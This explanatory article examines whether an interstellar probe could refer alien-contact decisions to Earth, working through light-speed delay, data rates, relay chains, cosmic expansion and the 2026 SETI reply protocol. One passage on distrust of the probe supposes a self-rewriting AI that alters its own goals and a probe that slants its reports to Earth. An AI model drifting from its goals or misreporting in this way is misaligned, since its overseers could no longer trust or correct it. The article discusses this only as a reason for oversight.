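# Light-Speed Delay and Whether a Distant Probe Can Refer Alien-Contact Decisions to Earth

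## Why a distant probe would want to ask Earth first

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star and studies what it finds there. Nobody has built one. The closest thing is Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn and which has coasted outward since. On 18 November 2026 it became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, the distance light covers in 24 hours, or about 25.9 billion kilometres. A command now takes a day to reach it, and the response takes another day to come back.

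The nearest stars are much farther away than that, a little over four light-years from the Sun (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year). A probe that found life there and asked Earth for instructions would wait more than eight years for them. Such a request is a referral, in which the probe sends a decision to Earth and waits for the ruling before it acts. The decisions that matter most here are contact decisions, the choices that would affect living things at another star or reveal the probe to them.

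### How today's spacecraft wait for orders

Voyager 1 had a fault when it passed the light-day mark. The mission team learned on 14 November that the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). NASA still receives the carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally conveys the data. Engineers used it with trajectory calculations to confirm the distance, and they can also tell from it that the antenna still points at Earth. They suspect a separate computer that collects and formats the data, and finding the cause could take weeks or longer, IBTimes UK reported in *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. By 25 November, NASA had neither fixed the problem nor confirmed where it was, according to Exame's *Voyager 1 chega a um dia-luz da Terra* (2026).

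In November 2023 Voyager 1 kept transmitting but stopped sending usable data. Engineers didn't notice until March 2024 that one section of the suspect computer was behaving differently from the rest, according to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*. A memory chip had failed. No single place in the remaining memory could hold the lost code, so the engineers split it into sections, stored them in different places and adjusted them to work together. On another occasion the spacecraft unexpectedly turned off its main transmitter and turned on a much weaker one, and NASA had to switch the main one back on from Earth. People in California worked out these repairs, while the spacecraft only had to keep running and keep its antenna pointed at Earth.

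When a spacecraft's software meets a fault it cannot handle, it enters safe mode, in which it shuts down whatever it can spare, protects power and communications, and waits. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes similar behavior in present-day exploration. Probes enter safe mode after navigation failures, and Mars rovers stop in front of unexpected obstacles or back away from them. The paper, by an engineer and a science-fiction novelist, is one of the few to ask what an interstellar probe would have to decide for itself.

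Safe mode works for Voyager because the delay is short and nothing else nearby is at stake. Ten rounds of question and answer take about three weeks. In that time little changes around the spacecraft, it needs no steering because it is coasting, and its silence affects only the scientists who want its measurements. Waiting still uses up some of the little time left for those measurements. Each of the two Voyagers loses about 4 watts of power a year as its plutonium decays, and NASA expects the present instruments to last until at least next summer.

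Ten rounds of question and reply with a probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would take nearly ninety years. Hein and Baxter conclude that a probe there could not wait for orders, for reasons to do with flying the craft. It would arrive from outside the plane in which two of the system's stars orbit each other, carry out a complicated manoeuvre to enter orbit, release smaller subprobes and coordinate their reports to Earth. If it paused partway through to ask for help, it would be far past the stars before its question reached Earth.

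Light-speed delay prevents a probe from relying on Earth for navigation, but it does not by itself rule out referring contact decisions to Earth. A probe already in a stable orbit could, in principle, wait nine years to learn whether it may land, provided that it lasts that long and the situation below stays roughly the same. Distance alone does not determine which contact decisions can wait.

### Bracewell's probe and its descendants

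The idea of a probe that would talk to the inhabitants of another star system goes back to Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford radio astronomer who returned to the subject throughout his career (Centauri Dreams, *Thinking about Bracewell Probes*, 2026). In 1960 the search for alien radio signals had barely begun. The physicists Philip Morrison and Giuseppe Cocconi had suggested listening at a particular frequency, and Frank Drake was building equipment to do it. Bracewell's *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) discussed their suggestion and proposed probes as an alternative.

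Radio signals weaken over interstellar distances, so an advanced civilization might send robot messengers instead. Time magazine later described such a craft orbiting a promising star at about the distance where a planet would have temperatures fit for life. It would send back any radio signals it picked up, and the echo would announce its presence. A June 1960 Press Association newspaper report, *Astronomer Thinks Message Waiting*, also described a recorded message that a radio signal would set off, perhaps with a television picture of the constellation the craft had come from. According to *Interstellar Probes*, Bracewell also thought messengers might be the more economical method if intelligent life is fairly rare.

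A Bracewell probe is an autonomous craft that waits near another star and talks to its inhabitants on its makers' behalf. Bracewell was thinking of probes that others might have sent here, but the design would work equally well for one sent by humans. According to Hein and Baxter's summary, he imagined civilizations a thousand light-years or more apart and machines of at least human intelligence. A probe already there could hold a quick conversation, whereas exchanging radio signals over that distance would take millennia.

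A Bracewell probe can converse quickly with aliens only because it doesn't consult its makers. At a thousand light-years, referring one decision to Earth takes as long as the radio exchange the probe was meant to replace, two thousand years, plus any time people spend deliberating. A probe that referred every decision would be little more than an expensive relay station. Bracewell's proposal therefore assumes that the makers trust the probe to make many decisions itself, and the case for referral starts from doubts about that trust.

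The number of decisions a probe might refer to Earth depends on its type. Hein and Baxter distinguish four types: Explorer, Philosopher, Founder and Ambassador. They list possible actions towards aliens only for the Ambassador. For the others, the likely decisions follow from what the probe can do.

An Explorer carries out a science programme that people wrote before launch, in a star system that telescopes have already surveyed. It might have to decide how closely to approach a planet, whether to let a subprobe land, and whether to leave. Hein and Baxter's Explorer uses the machine learning of 2018, which performs poorly in surroundings unlike its training data. Their formula for its performance falls to zero as the new system grows less like ours, though they assume this more than they derive it. Still, life would be about the least familiar thing an Explorer could meet, so it would be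 least prepared for the decision that people cared about most.

A Philosopher devises its own research, forms hypotheses and tests them, within limits such as planetary protection (the rules against carrying microbes from one world to another). It can also make subprobes or replicas from local material, so it has to decide whether to mine and whether to copy itself. If it sends copies of itself on, each one may face its own contact decisions elsewhere.

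Hein and Baxter illustrate this type of probe with Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels* (1990), in which a probe at Alpha Centauri observes circular structures on a planet, hypothesises that aliens made them, and later disproves it. If the probe had consulted Earth as soon as it formed the hypothesis, people there could easily have spent years debating a question the probe had already answered.

Founders work on a larger scale. They would build habitats for humans, perhaps raise the first colonists from embryos, and possibly change the conditions of a whole planet. The decisions to mine and to intervene are most serious for a Founder, because nobody could restore a planet it had remade. A smaller decision can also include a more serious one. Hein and Baxter describe a probe that would engineer microbes and settle them on a planet ahead of human colonists if the planet is sterile. In that plan,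 judging that nothing lives there is the contact decision.

The Ambassador type descends directly from Bracewell's idea. It handles a first meeting with an extraterrestrial intelligence, and Hein and Baxter imagine it observing, making contact, sending a message, withdrawing, or even destroying itself if the other side proves hostile. So it has to decide whether to signal first, whether to reply, and what to say. Its software need not have its own craft and could travel aboard an Explorer or a Philosopher, so the question of whether to reply to a civilization might come up on a mission that nobody planned for contact.

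None of the four types has been built. Extrapolating from the computers of 2018, Hein and Baxter estimate that for a 2050s probe with the processing power of a human brain, the part that arrives would have a mass of about 260 tonnes, most of it solar cells and radiators. Voyager 1 has no destination, and will pass within 1.7 light-years of another star in about 40,000 years, according to Moon (2026) in *NASA's Voyager 1 space probe is now one light-day away from Earth*.

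### Why people might want Earth to decide

One reason is legitimacy, since a probe that signals to another civilization does so in the name of everyone on Earth, though very few people will have had a say in how it behaves. Bracewell considered a similar problem for an alien probe contacting Earth. He thought it should avoid stirring up rivalries by speaking through a "competent worldwide entity", and he gave NASA as an example, though it is an agency of one government.

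Hein and Baxter suggest that people could publicly debate and agree on a policy before launch to guide the probe's choices. It would draw on planetary protection rules and on the first SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) protocol, the forerunner of the 2026 declaration. People would then be consenting in advance, and only to the cases somebody had thought of. The Voyager probes already carry the result of such an advance decision. Each has a Golden Record of sounds and images from Earth, meant for any civilization that might find it, and nobody can now revise the contents. If a probe could refer decisions to Earth, people could consent to the actual case, knowing the facts. The inhabitants of the other planet would have no vote under either arrangement.

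Then there are the stakes, which run in both directions. Hein and Baxter want the probe to obey a "Prime Directive", *Star Trek*'s rule against interfering with other cultures, and they also want it to avoid exposing humanity to harm, for instance by revealing Earth's location to a hostile civilization. It might even disguise the path by which it arrived. (A referral is itself a transmission aimed at Earth, so asking permission carries a little of the risk that the permission is about.)

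They go further and argue that an encounter would very probably be uncooperative, since two agents with separate origins would be unlikely to share a reward function, the score that defines what an agent is trying to achieve. This seems hasty, because the two sides' aims will differ but that doesn't have to lead to conflict. A buyer and a seller want different things, and both gain from the sale. But the case for caution doesn't depend on hostility, because a mistake could be very large and irreversible.

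The remaining reason is distrust of the machine. An Explorer might not be capable of making the decision. A Philosopher might change on the way and arrive with different aims from those it had at launch. One design that Hein and Baxter consider for it, the Gödel machine, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. It can also rewrite the utility function that adds up that reward. Hein and Baxter call the safety of such a system an open research question.

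The worry for an Ambassador is that the other side may be a more capable artificial intelligence. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. Hein and Baxter take X to be "the alien program is safe" and conclude that a probe weaker in deduction than the alien program cannot establish its safety. This conclusion depends more on the assumption that the probe is weaker than on the theorem, and the lack of a general proof doesn't mean that any particular exchange would end badly. More importantly, people on Earth could not supply the proof either. This worry favours referral only if Earth has become much more capable than the probe since launch, which is quite possible over a voyage of decades or centuries.

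Referral also requires trust. Earth would know only what the probe reported, and a probe whose aims had changed could slant the question as easily as it could make a bad decision. Distrust is therefore a reason for referral only when people trust the probe to report honestly and wait, but not to choose. It is coherent to trust a probe only this far, as most organisations do with junior staff.

If the makers of a probe want Earth to decide, they need to know whether Earth can answer in time and what the probe can do while it waits. The answer time, from question to ruling, includes the signal's journey in both directions and the deliberation time, which is the years Earth needs to receive, check, debate and answer the question. A holding action is anything the probe does in the meantime to keep later choices open, and watching quietly from a distant orbit is the obvious candidate.

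A probe that waits for Earth's answer may lose the choice it asked about. Every choice has an option lifetime, the period before events make it unavailable. If Earth's answer would take longer than that to arrive, the probe has to rely on either standing instructions or delegated judgement. Standing instructions are rules that people fix before launch or send later for the probe to apply without asking. Delegated judgement is authority for the probe to decide for itself within stated limits.

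## How long an answer takes to arrive

### The round trip

Suppose a probe has settled into orbit around a star d light-years from Earth and sends home a question. The signal takes d years to get there. People on Earth spend D years deliberating, and the ruling takes another d years to travel back. For a probe that stays where it is, the answer time T is

T = 2d + D

The round-trip signal time, 2d, depends only on distance, so no technology can shorten it. The time Earth takes to reply, D, depends mostly on people. The table leaves out D, so its figures apply only if Earth replies as soon as it receives the question.

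| Distance (light-years) | Question and answer, 2d (years) | If Earth has to ask something back first, 4d (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Proxima Centauri, the star nearest the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away. Bracewell imagined civilizations a thousand light-years apart, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. Of these distances, only Proxima's is short enough for a probe to ask Earth a question and receive the answer within a human lifetime.

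The last column covers the case in which Earth needs more information before it can rule. Each request for clarification adds another full answer time, so a ruling that needs k exchanges takes k(2d + D) years. The probe should therefore put everything Earth might want to know in its first message.

If a visitor from a home 200 light-years away had reached Earth in 1626 and asked its makers whether to show itself, the question would have reached them in 1826, and an immediate reply would have arrived in 2026. Its makers could have known nothing about Earth after 1626, when people had sailing ships and muskets, but the visitor would be acting on their decision on a planet with radio telescopes and nuclear weapons.

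Regular reports would not have closed that gap. The visitor could have reported to its makers every year, and they could have sent a new ruling every year, but each ruling would have been based on a report that was 400 years old by the time the ruling arrived. The makers would have had to predict four centuries of human history or send a ruling that would be right whatever had happened.

### Instructions sent during the voyage

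A probe can also receive messages while it travels, so it need not arrive with only the orders it had at launch. Write b for its speed fraction, its speed divided by the speed of light. The voyage takes d/b years, and a message from Earth covers the same distance in d years. The last message to meet the probe at its destination therefore leaves Earth d years before the probe gets there, which is

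d/b − d = d(1 − b)/b years after launch.

A probe with b = 0.1 takes 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, and Earth can keep revising its instructions for the first 900. A probe with b = 0.99 arrives after 101 years, and the last message to reach it by then left Earth about one year after launch. Each probe's newest instructions are 100 years old on arrival, but the slow probe's can draw on 900 years of further thought on Earth, compared with about one year for the fast probe's.

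People write these updates before anyone has seen the destination up close. Until the probe arrives, Earth has only its telescopes, which show the star as it was d years earlier. The instructions can improve as people learn more or change their minds, but they can't respond to anything the probe finds.

Existing probe designs are relatively slow. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that a craft would need to travel at 0.085 of light speed, about 1,500 times the speed of Voyager 1, to reach Proxima in 50 years. Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society studied in the 1970s, was meant to reach 0.123 of light speed on its way to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. Ignoring the time spent accelerating, the voyage would take about 49 years, and Earth could send revised instructions during the first 43. A rocket driven by the fragments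 of nuclear fission might take a thousand years to reach Proxima, and Earth could send it new instructions in all but the last four.

Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, estimates a maximum b of around 0.1 for any craft that carries its own fuel and doesn't use antimatter, and expects collisions with interstellar dust to impose a similar limit. So b = 0.99 is a limiting case, since nobody knows how to build a probe that fast. At the speeds engineers have studied, Earth can update a probe for roughly nine-tenths of the way.

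All this assumes that the probe stops when it gets there, which is difficult. Bailer-Jones points out that a rocket that has to brake needs the square of a flyby rocket's mass ratio (its mass with fuel divided by its mass without). If a flyby needs a ratio of 100, going into orbit needs 10,000. The other leading design is a thin sail weighing a few grams, which lasers push from home. It has no way to brake, so it would pass through the target system in a few hours.

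A sail like that would receive Earth's reply too late to act on it. If it passes Proxima 50 years after launch, at 8.5% of light speed, a question it sends from there reaches Earth just over four years later. Even if Earth answers immediately, the reply catches up with the sail 59 years after launch, about 0.8 light-years beyond the star.

Bailer-Jones expects that anyone who built the lasers would launch hundreds or thousands of sails, because each sail costs little compared with the lasers. One sail could then ask Earth for a ruling on behalf of a later one. If the star is d light-years away and Earth takes D years to decide, a sail launched 2d + D years after the first would reach the star at the same time as the ruling.

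### Correcting a moving front

The delay gets much worse if a Philosopher sends out copies of itself and the copies do the same. The front is the moving outer edge of the region that these self-replicating probes have reached. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, that such probes could cover most of the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes a million years.

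Suppose that people on Earth find a mistake in the probes' instructions t years after launch and broadcast a correction. By then the front is bt light-years away. The signal gains 1 − b light-years on it each year, so it catches up after bt/(1 − b) years, which is t/(1 − b) years after launch. With b = 0.1, a correction sent in year 100 catches the front in year 111. With b = 0.99, it catches the front in year 10,000, when the front is 9,900 light-years from Earth. Until then, the probes at the front would keep repeating the mistake in every new system they reached.

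A question that starts at the front takes longer to settle, because it has to come home first. Say that a probe at the front asks when the front's radius is r. That happens r/b years after launch, and the question reaches Earth r years later. If Earth answers at once, its reply is in effect a correction sent in year r/b + r, so it overtakes the front at year (r/b + r)/(1 − b). Multiplying by b gives the front's radius at that moment:

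r(1 + b)/(1 − b)

The sail that flew past Proxima obeys the same formula, since it too is moving away from the reply.

| Front speed (b) | Year in which a correction sent in year 100 catches the front | Radius of the front when the answer catches it | Volume inside the front by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 1.22r | 1.8 times as large |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3r | 27 times as large |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 199r | 7.9 million times as large |

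In the middle row, a probe at 100 light-years sends its question in year 200. If it stays there, the answer arrives in year 400, after a 200-year round trip. By then the front has moved out to 200 light-years, and the answer doesn't reach the outermost copies until year 600, at 300 light-years. By that time the probes have entered 26 times as much new space as they occupied when the question was sent. If the question was whether to mine worlds that might have life, that new space could contain many more of them.

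Each year Earth spends deliberating lets the front travel b/(1 − b) light-years farther before the ruling reaches it. That distance is about a ninth of a light-year at b = 0.1, one light-year at b = 0.5, and 99 light-years at b = 0.99.

Once the front is very large, its volume overstates the number of stars inside it, because the Milky Way is a disk, which Hippke takes to be about 2,000 light-years thick. A front that was 100 light-years out when the question was sent, moving at 0.99 of light speed, would be 19,900 light-years out when the answer reached it, and most of that sphere would lie above or below the disk. If stars were spread evenly through the disk, the number inside the front would have grown by a factor of roughly 600,000, while the volume would have grown by a factor of 7.9 million.

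The more important qualification is that the b in these formulas is the average speed with stops included, and probes that stop to mine and build copies advance more slowly than they cruise. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that a civilization could explore the galactic disk in between 50 million and a billion years. Even the quicker figure implies an average speed of about 0.002 of light speed. At that speed, a front 100 light-years from Earth would advance only 0.4 light-years during the 200 years it took to get an answer, which isn't usually enough to reach another star. Nearly every question could then be settled before the probes got any farther, provided that they waited.

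### What the signal can carry

The formulas so far assume a question arrives all at once. A real message takes time to transmit, sometimes years if the signal is weak. That time counts towards D, because people on Earth can't finish considering a message they are still receiving.

The signal is weak because of diffraction, which spreads any beam of light or radio waves as it travels. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (Gertz and Marcy, 2022) gives the example of a one-metre laser transmitter aimed from the Solar System at Alpha Centauri, whose beam is about 15 million kilometres wide when it arrives. A one-square-metre receiver there catches one of every 200 billion billion photons, or particles of light, that left the transmitter.

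Engineers calculate what gets through with the Friis equation:

received power ≈ P × A₁ × A₂ / (λ² × d²)

Here P is the transmitter's power, A₁ and A₂ are the areas of the transmitting and receiving antennas or mirrors, λ is the wavelength, and d is the distance in the same units as the wavelength. The d² term expresses the inverse-square law, so at twice the distance, a quarter of the power arrives.

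The New Horizons spacecraft flew past Pluto in 2015 with two 12-watt radio transmitters and a 2.1-metre dish. According to Bailer-Jones, it sent data to a 70-metre dish on Earth at one or two thousand bits per second, and 6 gigabytes took 15 months to arrive. Proxima is about 8,000 times as far away as Pluto, so the same equipment there would deliver a signal more than 60 million times weaker. He calculates that a 10-watt transmitter with a one-metre dish at Proxima, using the same radio wavelength, would deliver about one photon to the 70-metre dish every six minutes.

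Shorter wavelengths spread less, so an interstellar probe would probably use a laser. With the same 10 watts at a wavelength of one micrometre, in the near infrared, a 10-metre telescope on Earth would collect two photons a second. A four-metre mirror on the probe and a hundred such telescopes on Earth would raise that to about 3,100. Each photon can convey more than one bit because its arrival time also carries information, and laboratory experiments have reached 10 to 20 bits per photon. The receiver also has to distinguish these photons from the glare of the star next to the probe.

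Estimates of the resulting data rate differ enormously:

- *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018) gives between 1 and 100 bits per second for a probe the size of a silicon wafer.
- Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes*, arrives at something on the order of one bit per second for each watt, from a one-metre transmitter at Alpha Centauri to a 39-metre telescope on Earth.
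- Bailer-Jones cites one study that found 266 bits per second for a 100-watt laser and a 30-metre telescope, and another that found 390 million bits per second.

The last of these rates is enough to stream video from Proxima. It assumes a 30-metre mirror on the probe and an array of telescopes on Earth equivalent to a single telescope 10 kilometres wide. Those two assumptions account for nearly all the difference from the slower rate, so the data rate depends mostly on how large a mirror and array people are willing to build.

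At 266 bits per second, the 6 gigabytes that New Horizons sent from Pluto would take 5.7 years to send from Proxima. A probe that wanted Earth to see that much evidence before deciding would wait over 14 years for an answer, even if people decided as soon as the last bit arrived. According to Hippke's network paper, a link of one bit per second would take two hours to send a short greeting, 90 days to send a book, and 250 years to send a human genome. A probe with such a link could send the news that it had found an organism almost at once and a description within months, but sending the organism's genome would take longer than a human lifetime.

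The probe therefore has to choose what to include. The slower the link, the more its choices shape what people on Earth believe they are judging, and they already had reason to worry about whether it would report honestly.

Earth's ruling is easier to send because it may be only a few sentences long and Earth can transmit with far more power than a probe can. The lasers that push a sail would need about 100 gigawatts, billions of times the power in these probe designs, and in principle they could also transmit instructions.

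Errors are a problem in both directions. On the internet, a computer that misses part of a message requests that part again. Bailer-Jones notes that lags of several years rule this out, so the sender has to include enough redundancy for the receiver to reconstruct whatever gets lost. This makes the message longer and lowers the effective data rate still further.

Probes travelling together can consult one another much faster than they can consult Earth. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) describes a swarm of tiny sails that would pass Proxima at a fifth of light speed. The 270 surviving probes would be spread across 100,000 kilometres and would exchange data at 10,000 bits per second, ten times the rate at which they could send it to Earth. Light crosses the swarm in a third of a second, so the probes could consult one another thousands of times during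 the flyby. If they sent a question to Earth as they passed Proxima, the answer would reach them about 6.4 light-years from Earth, more than two light-years past the star.

### Relay chains

Relays along the way can compensate for a weak link by receiving the signal and sending it on. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, a relay at the halfway point lets each transmitter use a quarter of the power for the same data rate, so the two together use half as much as a single transmitter would. With nine evenly spaced relays, each of the ten hops needs a hundredth of the power, so the total is a tenth.

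Gertz and Marcy analyse relays for an alien probe in our Solar System reporting home, but the physics is the same for a human probe. They find that the data rate between two identical relays rises with the fourth power of their mirror size, because larger mirrors help both the sender and the receiver, and falls with the square of the distance between them. They consider relays every 0.01 light-years, or about 420 between the Sun and Alpha Centauri. One-metre relays at that spacing could deliver 50 million photons per second to each square metre of the next relay's mirror for a million years. A single transmitter with the same energy supply, sending directly, would deliver almost 200,000 times fewer.

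That calculation generously gives each relay the energy from turning 10 kilograms of matter entirely into light, about a hundred times what Gertz and Marcy attribute to the fission of 100 kilograms of uranium. But even at a hundredth of the rate, the chain would be far better than a direct link.

Building the relay chain looks harder. Gertz and Marcy suggest that each relay might cost no more than a luxury car and could leave the Solar System at little more than escape speed. Voyager 1 travels at about that speed, and after 49 years it has covered just over a quarter of the distance to the first relay's position. At Voyager's speed, a relay would need about 75,000 years to reach the far end of the chain. Faster relays would have to carry a way to brake. The chain would also need maintenance. If one relay fails, its neighbours can communicate directly, but over twice the distance and at a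 quarter of the data rate, which slows the whole chain until the other relays move to close the gap.

Another idea is to use the Sun as a lens. Its gravity bends passing light towards a focus that begins about 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and a spacecraft there could pick up very faint signals. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) calculates that small probes working at around a watt could reach 10 million bits per second this way. Gertz and Marcy are doubtful because the useful part of the focus is only a few metres across, and the planets' gravity moves the Sun by about a million kilometres over several years, so the spacecraft would burn fuel constantly to stay in line.

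If relays raise the rate from 266 bits per second to a few million, Earth receives the probe's 6 gigabytes in hours instead of years, and D shrinks accordingly, but 2d does not change. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical computers the size of planetary systems, describes the same limit. However much power such a machine had, the speed of light would still set a minimum time for one part to signal another.

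If anything, relays delay the signal slightly. Hippke expects interstellar nodes to store each message before forwarding it, and perhaps to send pieces of it by different routes. If each of 420 relays held a message for an hour, the chain would add two and a half weeks each way. The only way a relay could answer the probe sooner than Earth is to make the decision itself instead of referring it to Earth.

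The Dyson Minds report notes that for large enough volumes of data, it can be quicker to load the data onto a physical medium and launch it than to transmit it. At one bit per second, a genome takes 250 years to send, whereas a craft flying back from Proxima at a tenth of light speed would deliver it in about 43. This could only help with sending evidence, because a yes or no would arrive sooner as a light-speed signal.

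### Where cosmic expansion ends the exchange

A signal weakens as it travels, but enough power can make up for that over very long distances. The *Optimal frequency* paper calculates that a gigawatt transmitter with 100-metre mirrors at both ends could send a thousand bits per second across more than 30 million light-years, well beyond our own galaxy. The calculation assumes X-ray wavelengths of around a nanometre, and Bailer-Jones says the technology for this does not exist. Even if it did, a question sent over that distance would be answered only after about 65 million years.

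Much farther out, some answers would never arrive. The expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent toward a distant enough galaxy will never reach it. Toby Ord (2021) writes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach only the galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, defines it as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe, and notes that it exists only if the expansion accelerates. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already beyond it.

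A round-trip signal can reach only half as far as a one-way signal. Ord puts the round-trip limit at 8.2 billion light-years, measured as the distance today. If a probe were already waiting beyond that limit, no question it asked now could ever get a reply. Earth could still send it orders that would arrive if it was within 16.5 billion light-years, but could never learn the results.

A probe that has yet to leave has a tighter limit, because the voyage uses up time as well. Ord shows that a craft moving at a constant fraction b of light speed gets b times as far as light would in the same time. He doesn't apply this to a referral, but the sum is short. Light has 16.5 billion light-years of travel left to it. A voyage to distance d uses up d/b of that, the question uses d, and the answer uses another d. The exchange can finish only if d/b + 2d comes to less than 16.5 billion light-years,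 which means that d has to be less than

16.5/(2 + 1/b) billion light-years.

Probes with b = 0.99 could travel to galaxies as far as 16.3 billion light-years away, but they could consult Earth only within 5.5 billion light-years, which is less than 4 percent of the volume they could reach. Probes with b = 0.1 could travel only 1.65 billion light-years, but they could consult Earth within 1.4 billion light-years, or 58 percent of the volume they could reach.

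The figures assume that the probes keep up their speed. Expansion gradually slows anything that coasts through space, and Ord estimates that a craft that never re-accelerated could lose up to half its range. The figures also assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. According to Ord, the limits would be roughly similar if dark energy behaved only a little differently. If the expansion turned out not to be accelerating, or stopped accelerating, a probe in any galaxy could in principle still send Earth a question and receive an answer. If dark energy grew stronger with time, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

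The expansion of the universe does not affect a probe inside the Milky Way. Gravity holds our galaxy together with the 54 others in the Local Group, and the space between them does not stretch, so a question sent from anywhere in the group can always reach Earth. Beyond the Local Group, Ord expects neighbouring groups of galaxies to have time for hundreds of round trips before expansion separates them for good in about 150 billion years.

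## What Earth would have to do to answer

To answer a probe, people on Earth have to receive its question, confirm that the probe sent it, check the probe's report, consult one another, decide, and transmit the decision. They, or more likely their descendants, then have to keep listening to learn the outcome. The table lists years from the moment the probe sends its question and assumes a deliberation time, D, of ten years purely for illustration.

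| Event | Formula | Probe 4.2 light-years away | Probe 100 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question reaches Earth | d | 4.2 | 100 |
| Earth sends its ruling | d + D | 14.2 | 110 |
| The ruling reaches the probe | 2d + D | 18.4 | 210 |
| Earth learns what the probe did | 3d + D | 22.6 | 310 |

Ten years of deliberation make up more than half of the probe's wait at Proxima but less than a twentieth at 100 light-years, so quicker institutions would help a good deal only at nearby stars. Distance also determines whether the people who decide live to learn the result. Someone who votes on a ruling at 40 and lives to 90 will hear the outcome only if the star is within 25 light-years.

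### Receiving and checking the question

The probe can't know whether anyone is listening until it gets an acknowledgement, which takes a full round trip at light speed. It should therefore repeat its question until the acknowledgement arrives. That way, if a war or a budget cut shuts down Earth's receivers for thirty years, the question is delayed by thirty years instead of lost.

The message could also be a fake. A hoaxer couldn't easily put a transmitter at the right point in the sky, but might insert false data into the receiving station's computers. The probe can guard against this by signing its messages with a code that nobody can forge without a secret number. A signature proves where the message came from, but not that the probe is honest or that its instruments work.

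That needs separate verification, and SETI scientists already have a standard for it. Principle 1 of the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), issued by the International Academy of Astronautics, recommends independent observations by several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments. The academy is a non-governmental body of space experts.

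Radio astronomers can meet this standard because anyone with a large enough telescope can point it at the same star. Such checks matter because a candidate signal can be a false alarm. *Beyond the Beacon*, by Garrett (2026), the astronomer who led the declaration's latest revision, describes one called blc1, which reached the press while scientists were still analysing it and turned out to be radio interference.

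A probe's report is much harder to check, because the probe is the only instrument there. Telescopes on Earth might confirm an odd atmosphere or a strong transmission, but not a group of structures seen from orbit. A second probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would need a thousand years to reach a star 100 light-years away. A stream of cheap sails launched over many years would work better, since later ones could re-examine whatever the first had reported. Otherwise people on Earth have to trust the report or ask the probe for more data.

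If the report includes a message from the inhabitants, people on Earth also have to understand it. Garrett describes *A Sign in Space*, an exercise in which the public tried to decode an invented alien message. Thousands of people took part. They extracted the signal within days but needed another year to interpret the picture inside it, a diagram of amino acids, even though humans had written the message for other humans to solve. Garrett thinks artificial intelligence might speed up the work, but systems trained only on human material could also produce a fluent interpretation that has no basis in the signal.

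### The rule that exists now

The closest thing to a rule about answering is Principle 7 of the same declaration, which the academy dated 1 June 2026. Under it, scientists should cooperate with international consultations on whether to reply to a confirmed detection of extraterrestrial intelligence and what to say, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. Until the outcome of those consultations is known, "no reply should be sent." The academy leaves the procedure for the consultations to a separate agreement, which does not yet exist.

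The rule doesn't mention probes and fits them badly. It applies to scientists who use astronomy and related disciplines to search for technosignatures, meaning observable evidence of alien technology. Artefacts count, so the rule might cover a probe that photographed ruins. It would not cover a probe that found microbes, because the academy excludes extraterrestrial life in general. The academy also excludes messages sent before any detection.

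The post-detection protocols are not binding. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group revising them chose not to have organisations sign, because it wanted everyone in the field to be collectively responsible for them. States and companies are not parties, and Garrett warns that a detection could prompt companies or self-appointed representatives to try to reply on humanity's behalf.

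The declaration also sets no deadline for the consultations. If they never finish, or nobody starts them, the rule forbids a reply forever. The missing deadline matters little for a radio signal from a star 100 light-years away, since the senders can't expect a reply for two centuries. A probe in orbit around an inhabited planet could face someone who expects a reply the same day.

Earth has long lacked a procedure for consulting on a reply. Principle 8 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) forbade a response before consultations and said a separate agreement would set out how to hold them. The academy's SETI Committee tried to supply that agreement in the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). In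 September 1996 the academy sent its proposal to the 63 nations on the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

The academy put both texts before that committee in 2000. The committee received the proposal without objection, according to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011). But that did not amount to adopting a procedure, and the 1995 text is still a draft. In 2010 the academy's SETI Committee adopted a shorter version of the 1989 declaration, and in 2022 it set up a group to revise that version.

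The revisers had trouble with the clause on replies. Their October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, and in August 2025 they offered a milder alternative for discussion. The present wording appeared that September. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports that committee members approved the declaration in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the academy's trustees then adopted it.

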